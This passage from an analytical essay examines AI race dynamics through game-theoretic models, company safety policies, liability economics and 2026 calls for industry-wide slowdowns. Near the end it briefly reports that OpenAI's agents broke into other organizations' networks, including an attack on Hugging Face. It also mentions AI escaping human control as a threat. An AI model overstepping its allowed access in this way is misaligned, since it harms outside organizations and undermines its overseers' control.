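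The case for the change follows from the argument for working at the frontier. If Anthropic stops and an equally capable but less careful rival continues, dangerous models arrive at about the same time, and Anthropic loses its revenue and influence. Defenders can also say that Anthropic never hid its intention to revise the policy. It predicted "rapid iteration and course correction" when it first announced the policy, and it followed a procedure for making changes.

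Critics thought the procedure was irrelevant. An Anthropic employee had written that a severe or willful violation of the policy would be a reason to resign. One critic asked why the February rewrite did not count as such a violation, since Anthropic had predictably changed the policy once it became too burdensome. The critic could not see what would ever count as a violation if a company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first.

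The defenders are right that a lone pause may achieve little when rivals are close behind. But the new condition makes the old promise much weaker. First place changes hands so often that a developer seldom has a large lead, so Anthropic would rarely be in the position where it said it might pause. The rewrite also weakens the case for having a careful company at the frontier. If Anthropic continues without adequate safeguards whenever a strong rival is close, it may keep building just as a careless company would. Its presence would then have to make AI safer through better safeguards, shared research or support for rules that bind everyone.

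### Startups that sell safety

A startup can also try to improve safety without training a leading model. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston argues that founders can make money by selling protection from AI's dangers. His 2016 list of slides for investors included none on a product's risks, but he now runs the Safe AI Fund, which invests in such companies. One sells technology that proves where an AI model is running, another develops insurance standards for AI agents, and a third defends small businesses against digital attacks. Ralston profits if they succeed, so he is not a neutral judge of the market.

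Ralston compares them with cybersecurity, which he values at $300 billion a year and which lets people trust the internet enough to do business there. The comparison works well for harms to the buyer. The email company would pay for a tool that stops leaks if leaks drove customers away, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers. Ralston concedes that profit alone is unlikely to deal with the most serious dangers, including AI systems that escape human control, and that these need public money and international cooperation.

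A consulting firm that wants to build safety startups added that customers give founders quick evidence of whether their work is useful. The firm admitted that this feedback could lead founders to perfect methods that work on today's models but fail on stronger ones. It also recognized that founders might shift from safety work to making AI more capable, or use the word "safety" mainly to sell their products.

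Some people who worry about AI object to nearly every AI startup, including these, because they think each one attracts more investment and so brings dangerous systems closer. The consulting firm replied that far more people already work on making models stronger than on controlling them, so a few safety companies would hardly change the pace. In its survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, about 70% disagreed that they should avoid research that might also make AI more capable. The respondents were already doing such research, so the result shows how the field sees itself more than whether it is right.

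Safety products can also increase risk by making customers more willing to use AI. Ralston counts wider adoption as a benefit. Suppose a monitoring tool cuts an email assistant's yearly chance of a serious leak from 4% to 2%. Total leaks would still rise if the tool more than doubled the number of businesses using assistants. The extra users may gain enough from the product to justify the extra leaks, but the people whose emails are leaked may not be the ones who gain.

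The objection about investment is weak against any single small company. The median seed round is about one twenty-thousandth of what Anthropic raised when it went public. If the email company paid $20,000 a month to use a model, Anthropic would need about 185,000 such customers to match its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. No founder could noticeably slow AI by refusing to pay. But a frontier developer's revenue is the sum of such payments, and the developer can use that total to persuade investors to fund a stronger model.

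## The view that speed pays each company and endangers everyone

A company has little reason of its own to prevent harm to outsiders, which economists call an externality. Competition can make this worse by starting a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because the others do, and all of them end up worse off.

A company may sincerely prefer a slow, safe industry and still hurry, because it controls only its own speed. The argument therefore doesn't depend on founders being greedy or careless. Several economists have modeled it mathematically, with companies racing to build dangerous AI. Their models show which assumptions lead to a race, and readers can then ask whether those assumptions hold for real companies. The models can't establish how likely a disaster is.

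### Why a leader gives up safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In it, several teams compete to build the first AI system powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, which measures how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system causes no disaster.

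A team gets 1 if it wins and its system is safe, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward the rival. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care which team wins safely, and at 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster. Among companies, enmity depends more on money than on hatred. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, suggests that a company may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because the first-mover advantage is fairly weak or because a disaster would threaten the wider economy.

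Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by choosing a level below s − D. Winning that way is worth almost s − D to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore undercuts the leader if s − D > s(1 − e), or equivalently if s > D/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses D/e, or full safety if D is at least e.

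| Leader's advantage (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can expect a payoff of 0.4 and the second team 0.2. If both chose full safety, the leader would still win and both would do better, with payoffs of 1 and 0.5. But the second team could then cut its safety to just under 0.8, win the race and expect almost 0.8 instead of 0.5. The leader would have to cut its own safety to get back in front, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the leader's safety fell to 0.4, where the second team would no longer gain by going lower.

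Adding teams tends to make this race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, the average gap between the top two is 0.2 with two teams and 0.1 with five. At an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60% with a gap of 0.2 and 80% with a gap of 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger increased when teams knew more about one another's capabilities. A leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety immediately.

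A change to Anthropic's safety framework fits the formula. Since February 2026, the framework has no longer committed the company to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, so the safety Anthropic promises depends on the size of its lead. But taken literally, the formula predicts that a developer with no lead will do no safety work. The top developers have been overtaking one another about every seven weeks, and they still test their models and pay safety staff. Customers, laws, employees and fear of accidents must give them reasons for caution that the formula leaves out.

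The teams also choose their safety level only once. A commenter on a forum post called *AI arms race* objected to a model with that assumption because a developer's investment in safety may change radically over time. A company could hurry while its systems are weak and slow down when they become dangerous. It could also plan to slow down but find a rival too close behind to do so.

### Why more companies may mean more risk

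Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied companies that must divide limited staff, money and computing between speed and safety. Safety work lowers the chance of a disaster for everyone, but it slows the company down, which makes it less likely to reach AGI first.

They found that when more companies share the same total resources, each devotes a larger part of its share to speed. A company with one equal rival can expect to win half the time if it lets the race continue, but a company with four equal rivals can expect to win only a fifth of the time, so it has more to gain by finishing now, even with a less safe system. AGI therefore arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

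If there are enough companies, they keep racing even though each expects the race to leave it worse off. In a simplified example with invented numbers, AGI is worth $100 billion to the company that builds it safely, and a disaster costs every AI company $100 billion, whether or not it joined the race. A company working alone would have a 6% chance of causing a disaster.

| Companies racing | Chance of disaster | Average result for each | Average result for one that quits |
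|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | +$35 billion | –$6 billion |
| 3 | 16% | +$12 billion | –$10 billion |
| 4 | 20% | $0 | –$16 billion |
| 5 | 25% | –$10 billion | –$20 billion |

With five companies, each has a 15% chance of winning safely, which is worth $15 billion on average, and a 25% chance of losing $100 billion in a disaster. On average, each loses $10 billion. If one company quits, the other four continue and the chance of disaster falls only to 20%. The company that quit gives up its chance at the prize and still loses $20 billion on average, so it is $10 billion better off racing. The critical number in this example is four companies. Above that number, every company would be better off if the race were cancelled, but none gains by quitting on its own.

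Dziuda told the University of Chicago's policy school that companies in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026). She and her colleagues think this may explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while spending billions to build it. The leaders' behavior is consistent with this explanation but doesn't by itself show that it is right, because leaders who exaggerated the danger to make their products sound powerful would behave in much the same way.

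The critical number reflects only the companies' interests. In the example, a race between two companies earns each $35 billion on average but exposes everyone else to a 10% chance of disaster, so the public might want to stop that race too.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes a disaster less likely when the number of companies is below a critical number and more likely when it is above. The invented figures can illustrate a possible reason. Suppose more computing power shortens the race from four years to two, and companies can earn 10% a year on their money elsewhere, so $110 billion a year from now is worth $100 billion today. With two companies, the shorter race raises the value of letting the race continue from $24 billion to $29 billion for each company. Winning immediately would be worth $80 billion,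 so the gain from finishing now falls from $56 billion to $51 billion. Each company then has slightly less reason to rush and can spend more on safety. With five companies, the race ends in a loss on average, and shortening it brings that loss closer, so the gain from finishing now rises from about $57 billion to $58 billion.

A limit on computing could therefore backfire where only two or three developers are competing. Where many are competing, the researchers' results support reducing the number of developers and then making sure the remaining ones have enough resources for both speed and safety. Consumers usually want more developers, since competition lowers prices.

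The claim that more companies mean more danger is not settled. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the three researchers, reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. Having at least two competitors matters, but each additional one makes the players less reckless. The effect of adding companies therefore depends on how the danger works, and people who want to merge AI companies for safety would first have to show which model is closer to the truth.

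### Launching now or testing first

Both of these models end with someone building AGI. Choi and colleagues studied a smaller decision that startups face constantly, whether to release a product now or test it first. Their model has two companies and two periods. Either company's product may be unsafe, and if one is, the other is more likely to be. If a company launches in the first period, both companies learn whether its product is safe. A company that waits can test its product, but the tests may miss problems. If a launched product proves unsafe, the company can withdraw it in the second period, but by then it may have done great harm, and the company bears only part of that harm.

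Suppose two startups plan to sell email assistants that run on the same frontier model. There is a 20% chance that the model has a flaw that makes both assistants unsafe, and a year of testing would certainly reveal any such flaw. A company that launches now earns $750,000 in the first year if its assistant is safe and loses $4 million if it isn't, an average loss of $200,000. In the second year, a safe assistant earns each company $2 million if they launched at the same time. If only one launched early, that company takes $1 million of the other's second-year earnings.

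| What the companies do | If the early company gains $1 million | If the early company gains $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both test first | $1.6 million each | $1.6 million each |
| Both launch now | $1.4 million each | $1.4 million each |
| One launches now: the early company | $2.2 million | $1.56 million |
| One launches now: the company that tests | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |

In the middle column, each company does better by launching now, whatever its rival does. So both launch, and each makes $200,000 less than if both had tested. This race to the bottom happens even though the tests are perfect and a company without a rival would lose money by launching early.

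In the last column, the company that tests while the other launches still loses $1 million, but the early one gains only $200,000 because it has to spend the rest on persuading customers to try an unfamiliar product. If both expect the other to test, both test. If either expects the other to launch, it launches too, to avoid being left with $800,000. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. A rumor about the other's plans is enough to start it, even if neither company wants to launch early, so a believable promise to wait could also be enough to stop it.

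Companies are more likely to race if their assistants rely on the same underlying model. Taking customers early helps a company later only if both assistants turn out to be safe, because an unsafe rival would have left the market anyway. If each assistant has a 20% chance of being unsafe, both are safe 64% of the time when the risks are independent, and 80% of the time when the risk comes from a single flaw they would share.

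Sometimes companies wait too long instead. Suppose tests reveal nothing, so only a launch can reveal the flaw, and the early company takes only $100,000 from its rival. A startup that lets its rival go first avoids an average loss of $200,000 and gives up only $80,000 in expected later earnings, so each would prefer to go second. If both keep waiting, customers never get a product that has an 80% chance of being safe and useful. People who defend early release are right to count this as a harm of caution.

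Choi and colleagues found that companies' behavior depends on how likely the product is to be unsafe. When the risk is fairly low, companies race. At a higher risk, they wait for each other. When it is higher still, neither launches in the first period, which is also best for their combined profits. Companies therefore hurry most with products they think are probably safe. Most AI startups think this of their products, and a founder can feel quite sensible while racing.

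To prevent such a race, Choi and colleagues suggest making companies pay for harm in proportion to the share of the benefits they keep, reducing the advantage of being first, and making companies less dependent on the same models. They doubt that governments have good tools for the last two. Where these measures fail, they think direct rules based on a product's risk, like the European Union's AI Act, may be justified.

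### Whether a worse disaster makes companies careful

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that companies won't stop racing, however bad the possible disaster is. If a disaster hurts every company equally, whoever causes it, the harm counts equally against racing and waiting, so it cancels out when a company compares the two.

Suppose someone will soon release a system with a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and whoever releases it first wins $100 billion if it is safe. If a disaster would cost each company $100 billion, a company that releases first expects to gain $60 billion, and one that waits expects to lose $20 billion. If a disaster would cost each company $10 trillion, the first expects to lose $1.92 trillion and the one that waits $2 trillion. Releasing first is better by $80 billion in both cases, but in the second case the company expects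 a ruinous loss even if it releases first. Tan calls the conditions in which companies still do better by racing, despite expecting ruin, the "suicide region", and it grows as the disaster gets worse. He therefore expects that even serious accidents, short of the end of humanity, will not slow the race to AGI.

The argument depends on the assumption that waiting does nothing to prevent the disaster. If the disaster is large enough, a small chance of influencing a rival can outweigh a huge prize. In the second case, if there is a 5% chance that a rival will wait too, so that nobody releases the system, a company that waits expects to lose $1.9 trillion, which is $20 billion less than if it released first.

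*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this influence. In its model, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances steadily in the background, and the companies risk disaster only when the more capable one is ahead of that research. Both race if the risk is low, and both keep to the pace of safety research if it is high, without any government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, because each company does best by matching its rival.

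Their formulas show when two equal companies would both be better off slowing down. Suppose each company's profits grow 20% a year at full speed, and safety research can keep up with only half that speed. Slowing to that pace cuts their yearly profit growth by 10 percentage points, so both do better by slowing down if racing carries a steady risk of disaster above 10% a year. Below that, racing is best for the companies, even though a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe would horrify almost everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and note that companies that cared about harm to society would slow down more readily.

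Tan mentions a third model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which companies cooperate once the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of being first. He says his result differs because the companies in his model are already racing and assume their rival will continue, while those in the third model are still deciding whether to race. This explanation seems right, and it makes the disagreement partly factual. Tan's conclusion holds for companies that believe they can't influence their rivals, while Fudenberg and Koh's holds for companies that can see each other slow down and have time to respond.

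### Whether one company can slow the others

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so," according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Amodei agreed but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce.

These answers don't show how hard the problem is, because Hassabis and Amodei would have given them in either of two situations. In what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both companies prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would cheat if the other paused. In a coordination problem, each would keep its word as long as the other did. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma need penalties for cheating, while those in a coordination problem mainly need to reassure one another. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay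 by someone who teaches philosophy, disputes the usual assumption that AI developers are in the first situation.

*Racing to Ruin* shows how much reassurance might be necessary. If each company strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they could either stop at once or race to the end, and with high trust an endless race becomes very unlikely. Quickly detecting that a rival has stopped generally helps. But with moderate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each company may wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

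This can be reconciled with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information made the race more dangerous. In their model, teams learn how close their rivals are and then choose a safety level once, so they cannot respond if a rival slows down. Publishing test scores might therefore intensify a race, while letting inspectors check that a company has paused might calm it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* adds that companies often use models internally before releasing them. The longer a company can hide a stronger model, the more it gains by breaking an agreement, so inspectors would need to see unreleased models too.

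Economists also disagree about what a company achieves by slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if one company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down in response, and all of them may be better off. They think a government project that put safety first could have a similar effect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful. When one of three developers slows to the pace best for all three, the other two slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would under a rule that bound everyone.

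Gan also estimated how much faster developers move when they compete. The estimate covers the period between AI that can automate AI engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing companies would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximized their combined gains, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

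Impatience explains little of the hurry. Gan assumes that future gains lose 0.25% of their value each month, so a single developer would accept another month's delay if it cut the risk by at least 0.25%. Each of three developers counts only a third of the risk it adds, so it would need a cut of at least 0.75%. But at racing speed, another month would cut the risk by 8.3%, and the developers still refuse to wait. Gan attributes the rest of the hurry to the prize for being first.

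The calculation is more useful as an illustration than as a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, and nobody has measured either. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose the speed in that scenario, which makes it less surprising that competition explains most of the difference in risk. With a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, competition explains about 44% of the difference on average, instead of 65%. If the chance is below about 12%, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition produces the assumed speed.

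Gan finds that if every developer published its discoveries immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead by hurrying. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. Gan also considers only the danger that developers lose control of an AI system. Business Standard's *The canary in the AI coal mine* warns that open models may help terrorists and hostile governments build weapons, a danger that immediate publication would increase.

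### How well the models describe startups

These models mostly describe a few frontier developers that share one enormous risk. If the email company's assistant leaks mail, by contrast, the harm falls on its customers and the people who wrote to them. A competing startup loses nothing and may pick up the customers. The leak is an ordinary externality, like a factory's pollution, and the company would have too little reason to prevent it even if it had no competitors.

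Even without rivals, a startup would hurry because its cash is running out. If a government gave the email company a two-year monopoly, the company would still have 18 months of runway and investors who wanted growth. Rules that reduce competition might ease the fear that a rival will take the market first, but they would do little about the pressure from dwindling cash and investors.

The model by Choi and colleagues fits application startups best, because they often depend on the same frontier AI model and have to decide when to launch. But it understates how hard accidents are to repair. If an email assistant exposes messages to strangers, for example, withdrawing the product doesn't undo the exposure.

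An application startup's payments to a frontier developer add very little to the shared risk, and no frontier developer would slow down because one startup did. The argument about racing therefore gives the startup's founder almost no reason to launch later. The case for testing the assistant has to be based on the harm it could do directly to people.

The models fit frontier developers better, but not perfectly, because most include a large, lasting prize for the winner and so far nobody has won one. If being first is worth only a few weeks of publicity, enmity is low and a leader can put much more effort into safety. Developers who expect AGI soon reply that the lead will be far more valuable then, when AI can do most of the work of building its successor. They may be right, but a company that believes the first to build AGI will win everything will race for it even if coming second later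 turns out to be fine.

### The 2026 calls for common limits

If no company can safely slow down alone, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together. Amodei argued for this in a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", saying that companies should develop more powerful AI slowly enough for safety research and public institutions to catch up. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

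This is what we would expect from the models. A company can accept inspectors without falling far behind, but it might lose the lead if it slowed down alone. Inspection may still be a useful start, because an agreement on speed would need people who can check whether companies are keeping it.

Pressure to slow AI development had been growing. *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* (Kim) describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic before his stock options vested. On September 8, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in posts that drew more than 100 million views. The next day, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted a slower race. After Amodei's essay, Altman, Hassabis and Musk expressed support for his idea, and more than 1,300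 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to help develop the tools for pacing AI.

Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings by Cory Doctorow and Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. The economic models give this concern some support. Bueno de Mesquita pointed out that companies may want common rules because the rules relieve them of the pressure to cut safety, so their support need not come from public spirit. In the example with five companies, a rule that allowed only two to continue would turn an average loss of $10 billion into a gain of $35 billion for each of the two, and would cut the chance of disaster from 25% to 10%. A rule can enrich the companies that ask for it and still protect the public, so lawmakers have to judge the rule itself. They might ask whether a new developer could enter by meeting the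 same safety requirements.

The newsletter Faster, Please! relayed one observer's warning that when companies complain of "competitive pressure", ordinary people will hear that the companies don't want to stop making money.

A second objection is that Chinese companies would not slow down if American ones did. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, dismissed the idea of an international safety treaty as "fanciful". The column in Business Standard answers that if China can copy or steal every major American advance, racing wins no lasting lead and only increases the danger. That is a good reply if copying is quick, because being first then brings little advantage. If copying takes years, an American developer that slows down could fall behind, and an agreement would have to include China.

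Others doubt that a long delay is worthwhile even if everyone takes part. One is Bostrom, who helped create the first model of the race. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Everyone alive will eventually die, and very advanced AI might extend their lives, so he concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. But he counts only the interests of people who already exist. If future generations also count, far more is lost in a catastrophe and much less is gained by hurrying, which favors a longer delay.

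On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. According to Gan, it commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits, but it sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In his model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up.

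Audits could still reduce the risk if they led companies to do more safety work, though the accord doesn't require any particular amount. The developers in Gan's model normally devote 5% of their computing to safety. Making all of them devote 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a companion paper (Gan, 2026), reports a similar improvement, to 51%, from taking computing away from customers early on, without delaying more capable models. These reductions are much smaller than the common rule achieves, but they may be far easier to get politically.

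Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely, and later events largely support him. When Anthropic went public two months after Amodei's essay, it had already promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. It will owe that money even if it slows down, and releasing fewer models would make it harder to pay.

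OpenAI's pauses are the main evidence against this view. The company stopped some of its training in 2026 and held back a model without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Its own systems had just broken into other organizations' networks, so it risked lawsuits, investigations and further accidents if it carried on. Evidently, a company will slow down alone when it expects to bear the consequences of its mistakes itself.

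## The view that speed is reckless when the harm could be severe

OpenAI stopped some of its training in 2026, when it stood to lose a great deal from further accidents. A startup with $4.5 million in the bank has far less to lose, even if its product could do as much damage. People who call speed reckless usually accept that it helps a startup survive and that the startup learns from releasing early, but they deny that either gives a company the right to risk other people's lives and savings.

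### People who did not choose the risk

A startup's founders and investors accept the risk of failure, and its customers accept part of the risk if the company tells them about it. But the people who write to the email company's customers never agreed to let an AI model read their messages, and they gain nothing if the company succeeds. Critics conclude that taking a risk can be wrong even when the average result is good, because the people who benefit do not compensate those who are harmed.

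Taken strictly, this principle would forbid driving, since every driver endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. Most people accept driving because nearly everyone benefits from it, drivers have to pass a test, and the law usually requires them to carry insurance. An AI startup seldom meets similar conditions. Nobody examines it before it launches, and it may be unable to pay the people it injures. The lack of consent is therefore a good argument for requiring precautions and a way to pay victims, but not for forbidding all risk.

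### Why a company with few assets takes too little care

A company is judgment-proof when the harm it causes exceeds what it can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects behavior. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs others $100,000 the same as one that costs them $30,000, since either would take everything. Such a person takes too few precautions, and also starts risky activities that would not be worthwhile if they had to pay for all the harm. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

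Suppose the ten-person email company has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost other people $1 billion, and a safety engineer who costs $300,000 a year would halve that chance. The engineer would save other people an average of $5 million a year. But the company could pay only the $4.5 million it has in cash, so the engineer would save it an average of $22,500 a year in damages. If the accident also destroyed the company's business, with an expected value of $25 million, the company would save $125,000 a year, which is still less than the engineer costs.

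A company's incentive to take precautions also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than proper care. Suppose a smaller accident would cost outsiders $10 million, and $300,000 of precautions would cut its likelihood from 10% to 5%. The precautions benefit society because they prevent $500,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company can lose only its $4.5 million, so the precautions save it 5% of that, or $225,000, and it skips them. Under negligence, they free it from liability and save it $450,000, so it pays for them. Shavell found that negligence generally gives the stronger incentive, although a company with very few assets will ignore both rules. Negligence helps AI founders less than it helps drivers, because courts have had little time to settle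 what proper care means for a language model.

Larger companies can deliberately make themselves judgment-proof, for example by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. A young startup is judgment-proof without any such arrangement.

### When an accident would cost outsiders $1 billion

A two-month head start is worth $5 million to the email company, and a fatal accident would destroy $25 million of its value. Counting only its own losses, the company could accept up to a 20% added chance of an accident in exchange for the head start. If the accident also does $1 billion of harm to others, the maximum added risk worth taking falls to about 0.5% ($5 million divided by $1,025 million).

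At an added risk of 1%, the company still gains $4.75 million by hurrying, and other people lose $10 million on average.

| Harm to others | Added risk at which hurrying stops being worthwhile overall | Average loss to others at an added risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $0 |
| $10 million | 14% | $100,000 |
| $100 million | 4% | $1 million |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | $10 million |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | $100 million |

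The example leaves out the benefits to customers and the chance that a rival's product would have done the same damage anyway, both of which favor an early launch. If having the product two months sooner were worth $5.25 million to customers, an early launch with a 1% risk would just break even for society. Other omissions favor waiting. Some of the company's $5 million may be business taken from a competitor, which is no gain to society. The calculation also counts a dollar gained by an investor as making up for a dollar lost by a stranger.

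A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the added risk. Fourteen similar launches without a fatal accident would be fairly good evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the risk was below 20%. Showing that it was below 0.5% would take about 600 launches. A founder can learn from experience whether haste is likely to ruin the company, but won't have enough launches to learn whether it is safe enough for everyone else.

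An email assistant with a few hundred customers could hardly do $1 billion of harm, the equivalent of ten million people losing $100 each. Harm on that scale is plausible for a startup whose agents move money for many banks, or one whose model could help someone make a virus.

### When there is no next trial

Economists have long argued that a company facing an uncertain and irreversible decision should often wait. As Tan summarizes this work, waiting is more valuable the worse a mistake would be.

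Suppose a startup has trained a model that would bring $10 million in benefits if it is safe. There is a 5% chance that criminals can use it to do $100 million of harm. A year of study would show whether they can, but the delay would reduce the benefits to $8 million. If the company runs the model on its own servers, it can withdraw it at the first signs of abuse and limit the harm to $5 million. If it publishes the weights, it cannot withdraw them.

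| Choice | Average result if the company can withdraw the model | Average result if it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $9.25 million | $4.5 million |
| Study for a year first | $7.6 million | $7.6 million |

Waiting to publish the weights is better than publishing immediately by $3.1 million, because it lets the company avoid the bad case. A founder who asked only whether publishing would do more good than harm would still publish immediately, since the average result is positive. If the company can withdraw the model, releasing it early is better, as supporters of iterative deployment would expect.

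Waiting helps only if study can reveal the danger, and it prevents little if a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model.

Trial and error works only if someone can try again after a failure. Robinson made this point about losing control of AI, but it also applies to smaller disasters. A startup that goes bankrupt after an accident cannot use the lesson, though other startups can. Many irreversible harms are smaller than bankruptcy, and a company can still learn from them. The email company cannot make a stranger forget a leaked message, but it can fix the fault before many more messages leak. The case for refusing to experiment is therefore strongest when the harm is both irreversible and very large.

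A risk that looks small to each founder can add up to a large one for the public when many companies take it. If 100 startups each take a 0.5% risk of causing a disaster, and their risks are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one disaster happens.

### How organizations with dangerous technology work

Nuclear power plants, airports and aircraft carriers run complicated, dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. Researchers call them high-reliability organizations and have tried to identify what they do differently. Their staff treat a near miss as a sign that something is wrong, not as proof that the safeguards work. They also distrust labels that make a problem seem routine. NASA employees classed damage to the space shuttle Columbia as a routine tile problem, and the shuttle broke apart on its way home in 2003. Staff at high-reliability organizations closely watch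 what is happening instead of relying on the plan, practice recovering from failures, and let whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do, regardless of rank.

A member of the team that runs an online forum applied this research to companies that hope to build advanced AI step by step. He argued that stopping has to be a real possibility at every step, and that engineers as well as executives must see being ready to stop as part of their job. Managers also need to plan what people will do during a pause, because idle employees worry about layoffs and press for a restart, and researchers who disagree with the pause can take their knowledge to a rival. He thought reliability had to be among the leaders' top three priorities, because anything lower would give way to deadlines. He based this on a decade of trying to change how groups work rather than on a study.

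He did not hold his own team to that standard. The team moved fast, and its faulty code once broke the forum's front page, which was embarrassing but did little harm. A small team can reasonably work that way when the worst outcome is a broken page, because preventing trivial failures wastes time. The email company could work this way on the layout of its settings page, but not on its assistant's permission to forward mail. It would also have to reconsider as the product changes. If the assistant gains the power to pay invoices, it immediately becomes more dangerous, but its makers still have the habits they formed while building a tool to draft emails.

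Those habits change slowly. A group of five Iowa hospitals reported fewer serious accidents after an effort lasting about eight years, more than five times the email company's runway. The forum developer therefore advised founders who want to build very powerful AI to stay small until they have a careful culture and know how to preserve it, which is nearly the opposite of Hoffman's blitzscaling.

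Readers doubted parts of his argument. One thought the makers of computer chips and self-driving cars were a better model, because they too are building something new. These companies often have a separate testing team, sometimes larger than the design team, whose job is to find as many important faults as possible. Another reader believed that only outside regulation creates such habits. A third gave a secondhand account of a high-security virus laboratory where highly educated staff had taken about a month of safety training and passed an exam, yet put off replacing filters and worked through the night. The account suggests that people can relax around danger because nothing has gone wrong yet.

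### Whether an accident would slow everyone down

Some critics think rushing AI development will end up slowing it. In a Straits Times column, *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), John Thornhill warns that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could set off a furious public backlash and lead regulators to overreact. If so, even people who want AI to advance quickly have a reason to be careful now.

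Nuclear power provides the best support for this argument. After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, Japan eventually shut down all its reactors. Germany, which had suffered no accident, closed eight of its 17 and set a date for closing the rest. The American record is less clear. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, regulators approved no new reactor for construction until 2012, but utilities had been canceling orders for several years before the accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly.

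Self-driving cars are a counterexample. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The state's governor suspended Uber's tests there, but the authorities let Waymo, a competitor, continue, and it started a paid service in the state before the end of the year.

Governments have responded unevenly to AI's own incidents. Illinois passed its AI safety law before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and California passed one the year before. Two months after the attack, The Straits Times reported, President Donald Trump said the only control the industry needed was a "strong and smart" president. The White House accord that followed was voluntary. New York adopted rules that apply only to chatbots that might encourage children to harm themselves.

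These cases suggest that a backlash spreads to careful companies when the accident is enormous and people believe every company's technology shares the danger. There are too few cases to predict what would happen after an AI disaster, and people remember accidents better when a backlash followed. Tan expects competition to keep the race going even after serious accidents.

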